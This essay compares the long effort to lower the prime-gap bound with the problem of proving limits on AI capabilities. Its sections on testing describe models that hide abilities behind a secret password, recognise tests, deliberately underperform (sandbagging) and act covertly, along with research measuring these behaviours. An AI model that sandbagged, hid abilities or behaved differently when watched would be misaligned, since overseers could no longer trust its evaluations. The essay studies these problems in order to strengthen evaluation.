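A test saturates when models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. For safety, the more important limit is the score above which the test no longer supports a claim that a model is safe, and models often reach it before the test saturates. Suppose a developer argues that any model able to carry out a full attack would solve at least 80% of a set of simpler tasks. If a model scores 50%, that supports the claim that it can't carry out the attack. At 85%, the test no longer supports that claim, but it doesn't show that the model can carry it out, since the full attack may be much harder than the tasks.

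Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had ruled out that any earlier model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but said it could no longer clearly do so for Opus 4. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could give this much help, but released it with the stricter safeguards required for models that can, including filters against weapons-related requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

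OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold for its "High" classification, but it treated the system as High anyway and turned on the corresponding safeguards. Both companies stopped claiming that their models were unable to cause harm and instead claimed that their safeguards would prevent it.

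In February 2026 Anthropic took a different approach to another threshold, which covers models that could automate AI research. According to its system card, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so they no longer helped to rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 respondents thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

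The survey is weak evidence for an upper bound, although people who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test misses. Even if the 16 were a random sample of independent observers, up to 17% of their colleagues could disagree, by the same calculation as for failed attempts. They also worked for the company whose model they were judging, and their impressions of what it couldn't do would depend on how they had tried to use it.

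A developer can also build a harder test that tells models apart again. But the new test supports a safety claim only if failing it is good evidence that a model cannot cause the harm. A very hard test may not provide that evidence, because a model that cannot break into a heavily defended simulated network could still be able to attack a poorly defended hospital. Until a suitable test exists, treating the threshold as crossed is safer, provided the safeguards work.

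### Is there a known barrier for AI tests?

The parity barrier comes from comparing two sets of numbers that a sieve can't distinguish, only one of which contains the primes being sought. A similar argument applies to testing a model only through its inputs and outputs. Suppose one model can't carry out a cyberattack, and a second behaves identically unless the prompt contains a secret password, in which case it attacks successfully.

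If the password is 20 random letters and digits, there are about 7 × 10^35 possibilities. A million tests would almost certainly give the same results for both models, so those results alone cannot prove that a model lacks the ability. A developer needs some further assumption or information, for example that nobody trained the model to hide abilities this way.

This limit is real but less informative than the parity barrier. It rules out a proof but doesn't show how likely a hidden ability is, and most missed abilities probably have more ordinary causes, such as poor tools. It also doesn't give a number for how far a method can go. Mathematicians know that sieve methods could reach 6 under a stated conjecture but no lower, so in 2014 they could see that 246 left plenty of room for improvement. Evaluators whose best result is six steps cannot calculate whether better elicitation could add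 one step or four.

Evaluators can partly get around the password problem by using information that input-output tests don't provide, just as mathematicians would need something beyond a sieve to prove the twin prime conjecture. They can inspect the training data, or they can fine-tune the model on similar tasks, which may bring out the hidden ability without the password. Neither method is guaranteed to work, because nobody has shown that every hidden ability would leave a trace in the data or respond to fine-tuning.

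For now, firm upper bounds are easier to get from the system under attack than from the model. Suppose a login requires a random six-digit code and locks after five wrong guesses. A model with no information about the code has at most a 5 in 1,000,000 chance of guessing it, even with elicitation methods that nobody has tried. This bound covers only guessing, so the evaluators would need a separate one for the chance that the model persuades an employee to read out the code.

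## Checking a claimed bound

Anyone can check the bound on guessing a six-digit code by doing one division, but checking a bound on H_1 takes far more work. In 2013 it meant reading a long and difficult proof. By 2026 software could check large parts of a proof, so readers could rely less on its author or referees.

### Reading proofs in 2013

Tao was skeptical when he first heard about Zhang's result, because many arguments about twin primes had failed before and Zhang had published little in the area for over a decade. He took the news seriously once a trusted friend described some of the argument and told him that the *Annals of Mathematics* had already refereed and accepted the paper. According to Polymath, this was enough for him to post a short comment about it online before he had seen the proof.

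Over the following weeks, participants worked through Zhang's and Pintz's papers in public and found the errors behind the June retractions. They then checked their own paper, which was going through several rounds of proofreading by late October. Kowalski planned a quick review but checked the whole text line by line and recalculated every numerical constant. He found one minor mathematical mistake, and no number had to change. The journal's referees then found a few more slips.

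Kowalski considered this exceptionally few errors and largely credited Tao's leadership. He warned that a similar paper could have serious problems if its authors wrote their sections independently and didn't fully master the rest. Wouter Castryck, who had searched for narrow tuples, admitted that he hadn't grasped every detail of the proof, which he found somewhat uncomfortable as a coauthor.

Participants could sometimes reject an idea without finding the faulty step. For example, Pace Nielsen realized that a construction they were attempting could not work because it would contradict the parity barrier.

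### What a reader of a Lean proof has to check

Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from its rules, from stated assumptions or from results it has already accepted. Proofs written for people skip many obvious steps, but a Lean proof must include them all, so it can be very long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of that theorem in 11 days.

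Nobody has to read those lines to trust the result, but somebody does have to read the statement at the end. Lean's public list of benchmark problems gives the 246 theorem in this form:

for every n, there are primes p and q with n ≤ p, p < q and q − p ≤ 246.

Without the condition n ≤ p, the primes 2 and 3 would satisfy the statement for every n. Without p < q, one could choose the same prime twice and get a gap of 0. Lean would accept a valid proof of either weaker statement, but that proof wouldn't show that H_1 ≤ 246. On Lean's public leaderboard, a program called Comparator therefore verifies each submitted solution.

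Formalization can also reveal errors that human readers missed. In January, Tao and Lin (2026) discussed a published paper that claimed one quantity was strictly less than another but showed only that it was less than or equal to it. Tao called this technically an error but didn't expect it to change the final bounds much. He asked for a note wherever the Lean code departed from the published text, so later readers could understand the difference.

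### Axiom's formalization of the 246 theorem

The company Axiom Math has formalized the 246 theorem in Lean. According to *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues, the project covers most of Maynard's 2013 paper but only the part of Polymath8b's paper that leads to 246, which consists of the larger region for the function F and the numerical certificate. The formalization doesn't need Zhang's difficult estimates.

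The team first wrote a blueprint, a version of the proof in which every definition, lemma and theorem has a label, a precise statement and a list of the earlier results it uses. They used these lists to graph how the results depend on one another, which gave them an order to work in. An AI system, AxiomProver, then produced the Lean proofs. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), AxiomProver can translate a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develop a proof. Finally, the team reviewed the code and organized it into a library called PrimeGapsLib.

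AxiomProver could build on Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, and on a prime number theorem project led by Alex Kontorovich and Tao. According to the benchmark list, Mathlib had no sieve of the kind needed. Aanegola and colleagues list 42 contributors, eight of them as mathematical contributors.

A blueprint divides a proof much as Polymath8a divided Zhang's, but into far smaller pieces. Someone can prove a single lemma from its statement and the earlier results it uses, without understanding the rest. Kontorovich says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend volunteered to solve individual goals in the prime number theorem project. Leonardo de Moura says in the same article that mathematicians value being able to work with people they have never met. They can do so because Lean checks every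 contribution the same way, whoever wrote it.

### How the checks on 212 and 186 were divided

Lean can also verify a proof that starts from stated inputs. It then checks a statement of the form "if A, B and C are true, then H_1 ≤ 212". The proofs of A, B and C are elsewhere, in ordinary mathematical writing or in a separate calculation. The table, based mainly on MathWorld's summary of 7 September, shows how this work was divided for four bounds proved in 2026.

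| Bound | Lean | Other programs | Ordinary mathematical writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 (Stadlmann) | – | Matrix calculation | The rest of the argument |
| 236 | – | Finite calculations in exact arithmetic | Analytic results, taken from the literature |
| 212 | The deduction of the bound from the inputs | The test that the ratio exceeds 4 | Five distribution estimates, a version of the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, and a way of splitting up the primes |
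| 186 | The deduction, including the distribution estimates | Bounds on numerical integrals | Two bounds on exponential sums |

AxiomProver generated the Lean proof of the bound of 212 from a description in ordinary language. Charton and colleagues list each input the proof takes as given. The five estimates among them are versions of the Type I, II and III estimates used since Zhang's work.

The numerical input is the claim that a particular polynomial in 45 variables gives a ratio above the required 4. A separate program calculated this with exact fractions, so there was no rounding error. Such a calculation is possible because integrals of this kind reduce to a simple formula. For variables that are at least 0 and add up to at most 1,

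∫ z_1^(e_1) ... z_m^(e_m) dz = e_1! ... e_m! / (m + e_1 + ... + e_m)!.

For instance, the integral of z_1 z_2 over a triangle is 1/4! = 1/24. The polynomial for 212 combines 846 basic terms, so the calculation is long, but every step produces an exact fraction.

Other parts of the proof are easy to check by hand. The tuple for 212 has 45 members, all of them even, and none ends in 8, so no member leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2 or remainder 3 when divided by 5. Charton and colleagues give a missing remainder for each of the 14 primes up to 43, which is enough for a tuple of this length.

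The same paper also has to prove inequalities for a continuous range of cases, too many to test one at a time. For example, to show that 2x + 3y ≤ 13 whenever x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 3, we can multiply the first condition by 2, multiply the second by 3, and add them. This proves the result for every such x and y at once. The multipliers 2 and 3 are a certificate that anyone can check. The proof of 212 divides its cases into 91 types with five conditions each, and has a certificate of this kind for all 455 combinations. AI evaluators have no such certificate to cover every elicitation method.

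The Lean proof for 212 takes the distribution estimates as given, while OpenAI's Lean proof for 186 derives them from two bounds on sums of complex numbers. The first bound is that certain sums of (p − 1)² complex numbers of size 1, where p is prime, have size at most 3p. For p = 101, such a sum has 10,000 terms, but its size is at most 303. The second bound is similar. Both go back to Deligne's work, and OpenAI takes them from a 1988 book by Nicholas Katz and a 2013 note by Fouvry, Kowalski and Michel, three of the mathematicians who had improved Polymath8a's Type III estimate.

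The remaining inputs for 186 are numerical. The final margin is only about 0.002%, so rounding errors might make an ordinary calculation wrong. OpenAI's program instead uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. If 1/3 is stored as "between 0.333 and 0.334", then three times that number is between 0.999 and 1.002. The true answer always lies between the limits, so the inequality holds if even the worst combination of limits leaves a positive margin.

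Large calculations are often easier to check outside Lean. In an archived chat from February 2026 about tables of prime gaps (Buzzard and Mehta, 2026), one participant had tried verifying the tables in Lean for primes up to 30 and didn't expect the method to scale anywhere near 10^18. Buzzard suggested verifying prime gaps up to 10^9 as an interesting goal for people who know the programming side of Lean well.

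Someone who formalizes one of the stated inputs can connect it to the existing Lean proof without changing the rest. Others can therefore use the list of inputs to find work to take up, much as Polymath8's participants used the table of records to see which number to improve next.

### Accepting a proof from a stranger

A recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far this kind of checking can go. The hypothesis bounds how much the number of primes up to x can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, and released about 17 million lines of Lean code without an explanatory paper. The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the proof the next day.

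According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), several checks supported that decision:

- Separately written tools compared the final statement with the version that experts had already approved in Mathlib.
- An independent rebuild of the code gave an identical proof, byte for byte.
- Several checking programs, including Lean's own, accepted it.
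- The main results used only Lean's standard axioms, so no extra assumption was hidden in the code.

Andrew Sutherland, who had searched for narrow tuples in 2013, maintains the records of these checks. On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another author's conventionally written draft proof of a more general hypothesis. Within hours, readers using several AI models had reported problems in it. They had to study the argument, whereas someone checking Alpöge's code could run a program.

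The checking program can itself have a bug. AInauten's *AI Used to Verify Toughest Mathematics Proof Yet* mentions a demonstration in which someone exploited such a bug to get a false, AI-generated proof accepted. Using more than one checker reduces this risk, because a false proof that exploits a bug in one will probably fail in another written separately. For 186, OpenAI used Lean's own checker and a second, Nanoda, while Comparator checked that the theorem matched the intended statement.

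An AI developer could write a safety argument in Lean too. If C(M) ≤ 8 and the harm level T is at least 9, then C(M) < T, and Lean would accept this immediately. But the reader would still have to decide whether to believe the two inputs, because they are the claims in dispute. The inputs to the proof of 186 are established theorems and a calculation that anyone can repeat.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

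For claims about AI models, the closest substitute for a proof checker is an outside reviewer with access to private evidence. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

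A mathematician would not accept a theorem with an inadequate proof, even if the theorem was probably true. METR had to give a best guess anyway, because Anthropic was already using the models. METR judged the risk to be low because the models aren't capable enough, so a more capable model needs a new argument.

METR's doubt about detection weakens the report more than it may seem to. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that the risk is high, and Anthropic's methods would miss a high risk nine times out of ten. If the risk is low, assume they always give a reassuring result. After such a result, the reader's belief that the risk is high should fall only to

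(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

If the methods missed a high risk only one time in ten, the same result would lower the belief to about 2%. These figures are invented, but they show why a reader needs to know how often a test would miss the problem.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have overrated the monitoring and had no way to find out. By contrast, anyone can see which inputs the Lean proof of 212 assumes. METR's verdict is useful to outsiders because it draws on evidence they can't see, but this also means they have to trust METR's judgment.

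### Models that recognize or fail tests on purpose

Unlike a proof, which stays the same when someone checks it, a model may behave differently during a test. It might recognize the test from unrealistic details, such as a company with only three employees and an unprotected file called "secrets", and then act more cautiously than it would in real use. It might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In both cases the score would be a poor guide to what the model could do, even though it accurately recorded what the model did in the test.

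In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case about 83% of the time. Chance is 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on agent tasks, the kind most relevant to cyberattacks.

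A model's recognition that it is being tested can affect the results. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also from 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. Its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model mentioned more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behavior. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

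Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo saw high levels of test recognition in early trials and decided not to give a formal assessment, because it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Deliberate underperformance matters more for a bound on capability. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow an instruction to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. Normal scores on general tests therefore can't rule out deliberate underperformance, although the result doesn't show that models do this without being told to.

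*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Tests that used only the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Training the models on a single correct demonstration of a task worked better, and consistently led the underperforming models to show their full ability.

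The same training sometimes also raised the scores of honest models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This hardly matters to an evaluator who wants to know C(M), because the score after training is the one to use either way. It is harder to know whether the method would work on a model that had learned to underperform in some other way, since these models were trained to do it for the experiment.

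### Proving which test was run

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes using cryptography to let strangers check at least one part of a capability claim: that a given model got a given score on a given test. A procedure based on this idea would have four steps.

1. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. Changing even one weight would give a different fingerprint, so the developer can't switch models later without being noticed.
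2. The evaluator chooses the test questions after the fingerprint is public, which prevents the developer from preparing a special model for them.
3. The developer runs the model and produces a cryptographic proof that these answers came from these questions and the weights with that fingerprint.
4. Anyone can check the proof and calculate the score, without seeing the weights.

It may seem surprising that someone can check a huge calculation without repeating it. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows how this can work for multiplying matrices, which is most of what a language model does. Suppose someone claims that AB = C, where

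A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8) and C = (19 22; 43 50).

To check that AB = C, we choose a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. For r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15), and both A(Br) and Cr are (41, 93). If the claimed C had 51 in place of 50, Cr would be (41, 94) and we would notice the error, though we would miss it with r = (1, 0). A random r catches any wrong C at least half the time, so 20 independent choices would all miss an error less than once in a million times.

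Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes 10^12 multiplications, while each random check takes about 3 × 10^8. Cryptographic systems use more elaborate checks that also keep the weights secret.

Producing the proof takes far more computation than checking it. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang described a system called zkLLM that could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The same run without a proof takes a second or so. If each proof covers 2,000 tokens, an agent that used all 2.5 million tokens allowed in the institutes' joint cyber exercise would need 1,250 proofs for one attempt, or about 13 days on one machine. Newer systems may be faster, but the leading models are probably also much larger.

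### Using attested hardware

Special hardware can do a similar job with far less computation. Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change, and a secret key that the manufacturer built in. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for testing models this way.

1. The developer loads the model into the protected area, and the evaluator loads the test program.
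2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of each.
3. The model takes the test inside the protected area.
4. The processor signs a record of the fingerprints and the score with its secret key.
5. A reader checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprints with the published ones.

In 2024, Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured how much the protection slows Nvidia's H100 chips. They found that typical language-model queries took less than 7% longer, with almost no slowdown for large models.

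The reader has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. Someone with such a key can sign false records. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer running the test in its own data center would have. An evaluator could reduce this risk by using a data center that neither side controls.

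Either technique would stop a developer from changing a score after the test. It would also stop the developer from testing a weaker model than the one it releases, provided that someone checks the released model's fingerprint too. The developer could still leave out inconvenient runs. If a model succeeds once in fifty attempts, the developer could publish 49 genuine records of failure and omit the success. The evaluator therefore needs to fix the number of attempts in advance and ask for a record of every one.

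Neither technique shows that the test was hard enough or that the evaluator elicited the model's abilities well. A signed record that M completed six steps establishes C(M) ≥ 6, but a genuine record that M failed a task doesn't establish that M can't do it, because M may have failed on purpose.

In the invented table of results for the ten-step break-in, a signed record could help confirm entry C, the unconfirmed claim of six steps. Entry B, the retracted claim of seven, could also have had a valid record, because M did complete seven steps, though it used a password the testers had left in a file. A record would not help confirm entry D, the upper bound of eight, because that bound depends on methods nobody has run.

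## Taking part when results, models and test material are secret

Other people can check a proof or a signed test record only after someone releases it. In August 2026 at least two parties had privately lowered the bound of 246 on H_1, and for a while neither published. The next few weeks showed how a shared bound moves when the people working on it compete and keep results to themselves. AI developers work more like this than like Polymath8.

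### The race of August and September 2026

OpenAI's account comes from Weijie Su's interview with 韩. Su, a statistician who had studied some analytic number theory, wanted to test an internal version of GPT-6 Astra on a problem he had known about since primary school. On 15 August the model lowered the bound from 246 to 240, soon after that to 188, and after more work to 186. Su called his role auxiliary, saying that he gave the model only simple prompts and that it came up with the new technical idea.

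On 22 August, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumor that an AI company had lowered the bound "significantly". The company was allegedly holding back the result to maximize its marketing impact, perhaps until it launched a new model.

Stadlmann had spent two years on the problem and used no AI tools. 梦晨 (2026), in *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子*, citing Wikipedia, reports that she had found a preliminary proof months earlier and was working on a stronger result when she heard that OpenAI was about to publish. She posted what she had, saying she couldn't compete with a company's computing power. This fits her preprint, where she gives "limited resources and limited time" as the reason for presenting only a modest improvement.

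| Date in 2026 | Who | Bound | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | OpenAI | 240 | No |
| By 30 August, the date on its paper | OpenAI | 188, then 186 | No |
| 31 August | Stadlmann | 240 | Yes |
| 3 September | Axiom Math | 212 | Yes |
| 3 September | Anthropic | 188 | Yes |
| 3 September | OpenAI | 186 | Yes |

Su is the source for OpenAI's private dates and for Anthropic's 188. A second post by theHigherGeometer confirms that 212 and 186 were both public by 20:52 UTC on 3 September. That time was already 4 September in Beijing, the date 韩 gives for Su's announcement.

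OpenAI therefore had an improved bound for 19 days before it told the public. Some of that time went into checking the proof and writing the paper, which any careful mathematician would also have needed to do. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same week it released the proof, as the rumor had predicted, but this doesn't show that the company delayed the proof to coincide with the launch. Su didn't discuss the rumor in the interview.

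The secrecy led to some duplicated work. Stadlmann and OpenAI each found 240, and OpenAI and Anthropic each found 188. Zhao Song and Song Yue submitted a proof of 236 to a public archive on 4 September, a day after OpenAI had released 186. Under the polymath rules, people who planned to work on a problem alone for a long time were supposed to tell the others, to avoid such duplication.

### A faster record and what it cost

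Judged by the bound alone, the race was a success. After twelve years without change, the public bound fell from 246 to 186 in four days. A delay of 19 days hardly matters by comparison. The companies also released proofs. Anyone could read OpenAI's 38-page paper or rerun the formal check, which covered most of the argument.

Part of the speed came from openness, though. Axiom's team built its proof of 212 on Stadlmann's ideas and announced it three days after she published them. If she had kept her method private for another year to get a stronger bound, Axiom's team would have had to find the method themselves.

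Tao drew a less cheerful lesson from the same events. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argued that a mere rumor about someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. Researchers may therefore stop sharing promising directions. Stadlmann's case partly supports him, because the race led her to publish before she had finished. It is too early to tell whether others will share less.

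According to 梦晨, Tao also recalled that 2013 began with a race, in which several people rushed to announce improvements on Zhang's bound and took less care over explanation and checking than they should have. Tao proposed Polymath8 on 4 June 2013 to turn this competition into cooperation. So even before AI companies arrived, somebody had to organize open collaboration among number theorists.

Tao illustrated his fear by imagining that today's AI companies had existed in 2005, when Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım published their method. In his story, the companies spend millions of dollars on computing, lower the bound to the low hundreds within about a month, and then move on to another benchmark. Nobody writes the arguments up properly, so they never reach textbooks or classrooms. Around 2010, a mathematician extracts something like Maynard's method from hundreds of pages of AI output but keeps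 it secret to avoid setting off another race. Maynard goes into a different field.

In the real race, unlike in this story, Axiom and OpenAI did write papers explaining their methods. But the story is mainly about what happens afterwards, and a paper is of little use to a field if nobody studies it. Maynard's weights became a standard tool because mathematicians simplified them, taught them and applied them to other problems. Nobody knows yet whether mathematicians will do the same with the ideas behind 186.

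Other mathematicians shared the concern. On 11 September, 25 Fields medalists signed the declaration in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They included Deligne, Maynard and Tao, whose work contributed to the prime-gap bound. The signatories objected that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work properly. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argued that answers alone are not enough, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. Tao (2026) suggested that AI companies compete to be first with a new mathematical insight.

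AI evaluators could tolerate a loss of insight better than mathematicians can. If someone gets the model M through seven steps of the simulated break-in, the lower bound on C(M) rises even if nobody understands how the model did it. But other evaluators need to know how it did it to repeat the result on new tasks, and defenders need to know to fix whatever the attack exploited.

The prime-gap result was a capability evaluation, since Su had set out to see what the model could do. OpenAI knew that GPT-6 Astra could improve on a famous theorem 19 days before the public did. The delay did no harm for a result about prime numbers, but if Su had found that the model could break into hospital networks, defenders would have lost 19 days of preparation.

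### Published answers with private methods

OpenAI went further in October 2026, when it released results on 372 open problems together. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

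Mathematicians could check the results without the prompts, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on them. Missing prompts matter much more in a capability test, because the prompts are part of the elicitation and a reader needs them to judge whether a failure is evidence that the model lacks the capability.

OpenAI did disclose that it had tried about 4,000 problems, which lets readers work out that the model made some progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%. Tao has warned that people seldom report the problems on which an AI tool got nowhere, so the public hears mostly about successes. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the bias could easily go the other way, because a developer that wants to release a model has more reason to report its failures than its successes.

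### Five reasons for secrecy

AI developers and evaluators have reasons for secrecy well beyond the timing of an announcement. The table lists five of these reasons, compares each with the prime-gap work, and gives the main remedy people have proposed for it.

| Reason for secrecy | Did the prime-gap work face it? | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Private weights and logs | Not in 2013, but in 2026 companies used unreleased models | Secure access for outside evaluators |
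| Dangerous details | No, since a smaller bound on H_1 harms nobody | Agreements to share findings with governments and other developers |
| Test questions leaking into training data | No, since a proof is valid whatever its author has read | Held-out tests, which evaluators keep private |
| Competition law | No, since researchers had no market to protect | Agreements limited to safety information |
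| A developer's interest in a low reading | Everyone wanted a low bound, but had to prove it | Legal duties to report |

### Private weights and logs

Polymath8's participants posted their code, data and many of their failed attempts, and lost nothing when someone else used them. An AI developer that published its internal records could lose a good deal, because they show how it trains its models, and a competitor could copy what works.

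METR's study of Anthropic shows how secrecy affects outside review. METR set out to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI doing part of the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

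METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
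| Range under other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A year brings almost two years' worth of progress at 1.9 times the old speed, but little more than one at 1.1 times, so a reader would want to know why METR preferred the higher figure. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called that judgment substantially uncertain.

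The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits much of the reasoning behind its conclusions. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing confidential information.

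This is better than a report that doesn't disclose its omissions, because readers know where the gaps are. But they can't reinterpret evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, and METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The remedy, secure access for outsiders, has expanded quickly but from a low base. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team had six members, with company hardware, desks and almost the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analysis but can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting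 firm Accenture.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give embedded evaluators the same level of access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. Both companies' arrangements are voluntary.

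Outside evaluators also become targets once they hold secrets. METR (2026) described two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. If every evaluator in a joint test held a copy of the weights, a thief would need to break into only the least secure one. Having evaluators work on the developer's machines avoids this problem, but gives the developer more control over what they can see.

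### Dangerous details

Mathematicians could publish every step of a new bound on H_1 because nobody can use one to hurt anyone, but some mathematical results can be used to do harm. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

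The companies reported their findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

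Outsiders have little information about the flaws. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement doesn't name an affected algorithm. Official descriptions also differed in tone. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while the NSA and two other federal bodies said the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if an attack is possible but still slow or expensive, but the public can't tell whether that explains the difference.

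A company can sometimes prove that it has a dangerous ability without publishing the method. Suppose a model had learned to factor very large numbers. A skeptic could multiply two large secret primes and send the company the product. If the company returned the correct primes, the skeptic would know that the ability was real. But attackers who heard about the proof would also learn which systems to study. Tao's remark about rumors applies here too, because people search harder once they know there is something to find.

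The companies could at least preserve the history by publishing a digital fingerprint of a full written account today and releasing the account once most systems had moved to the new standards. Readers could then use the fingerprint to confirm that the account hadn't changed. They would have to wait years, but they would learn what each company had known by the date of the fingerprint.

When two parties find dangerous flaws separately, they can learn something by comparing lists. Suppose one company has found 12 flaws and another has found 10, with 6 on both lists. The second company found half of the first company's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws that such methods can detect. That suggests a total of about

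12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The two companies have found 16 flaws between them, so about 4 remain. If only 2 flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, with about 40 still to find. These numbers are invented, and the method assumes that the searches are independent. Two companies with similar models would probably both find the easiest flaws first, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Still, neither company could make even this rough estimate from its own list. The US government has received reports from both, so it may be able to compare the lists without either company showing its findings to the other.

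In 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. This agreement helps the companies protect themselves, but it gives independent evaluators no right to see what they share.

### Tests that leak into training data

When GPT-6 Astra worked on prime gaps, it could draw on everything mathematicians had published about them, and this didn't make its proof any less valid. But if a model has seen the answers to a test, its score no longer shows how well it would do on similar tasks it hasn't seen.

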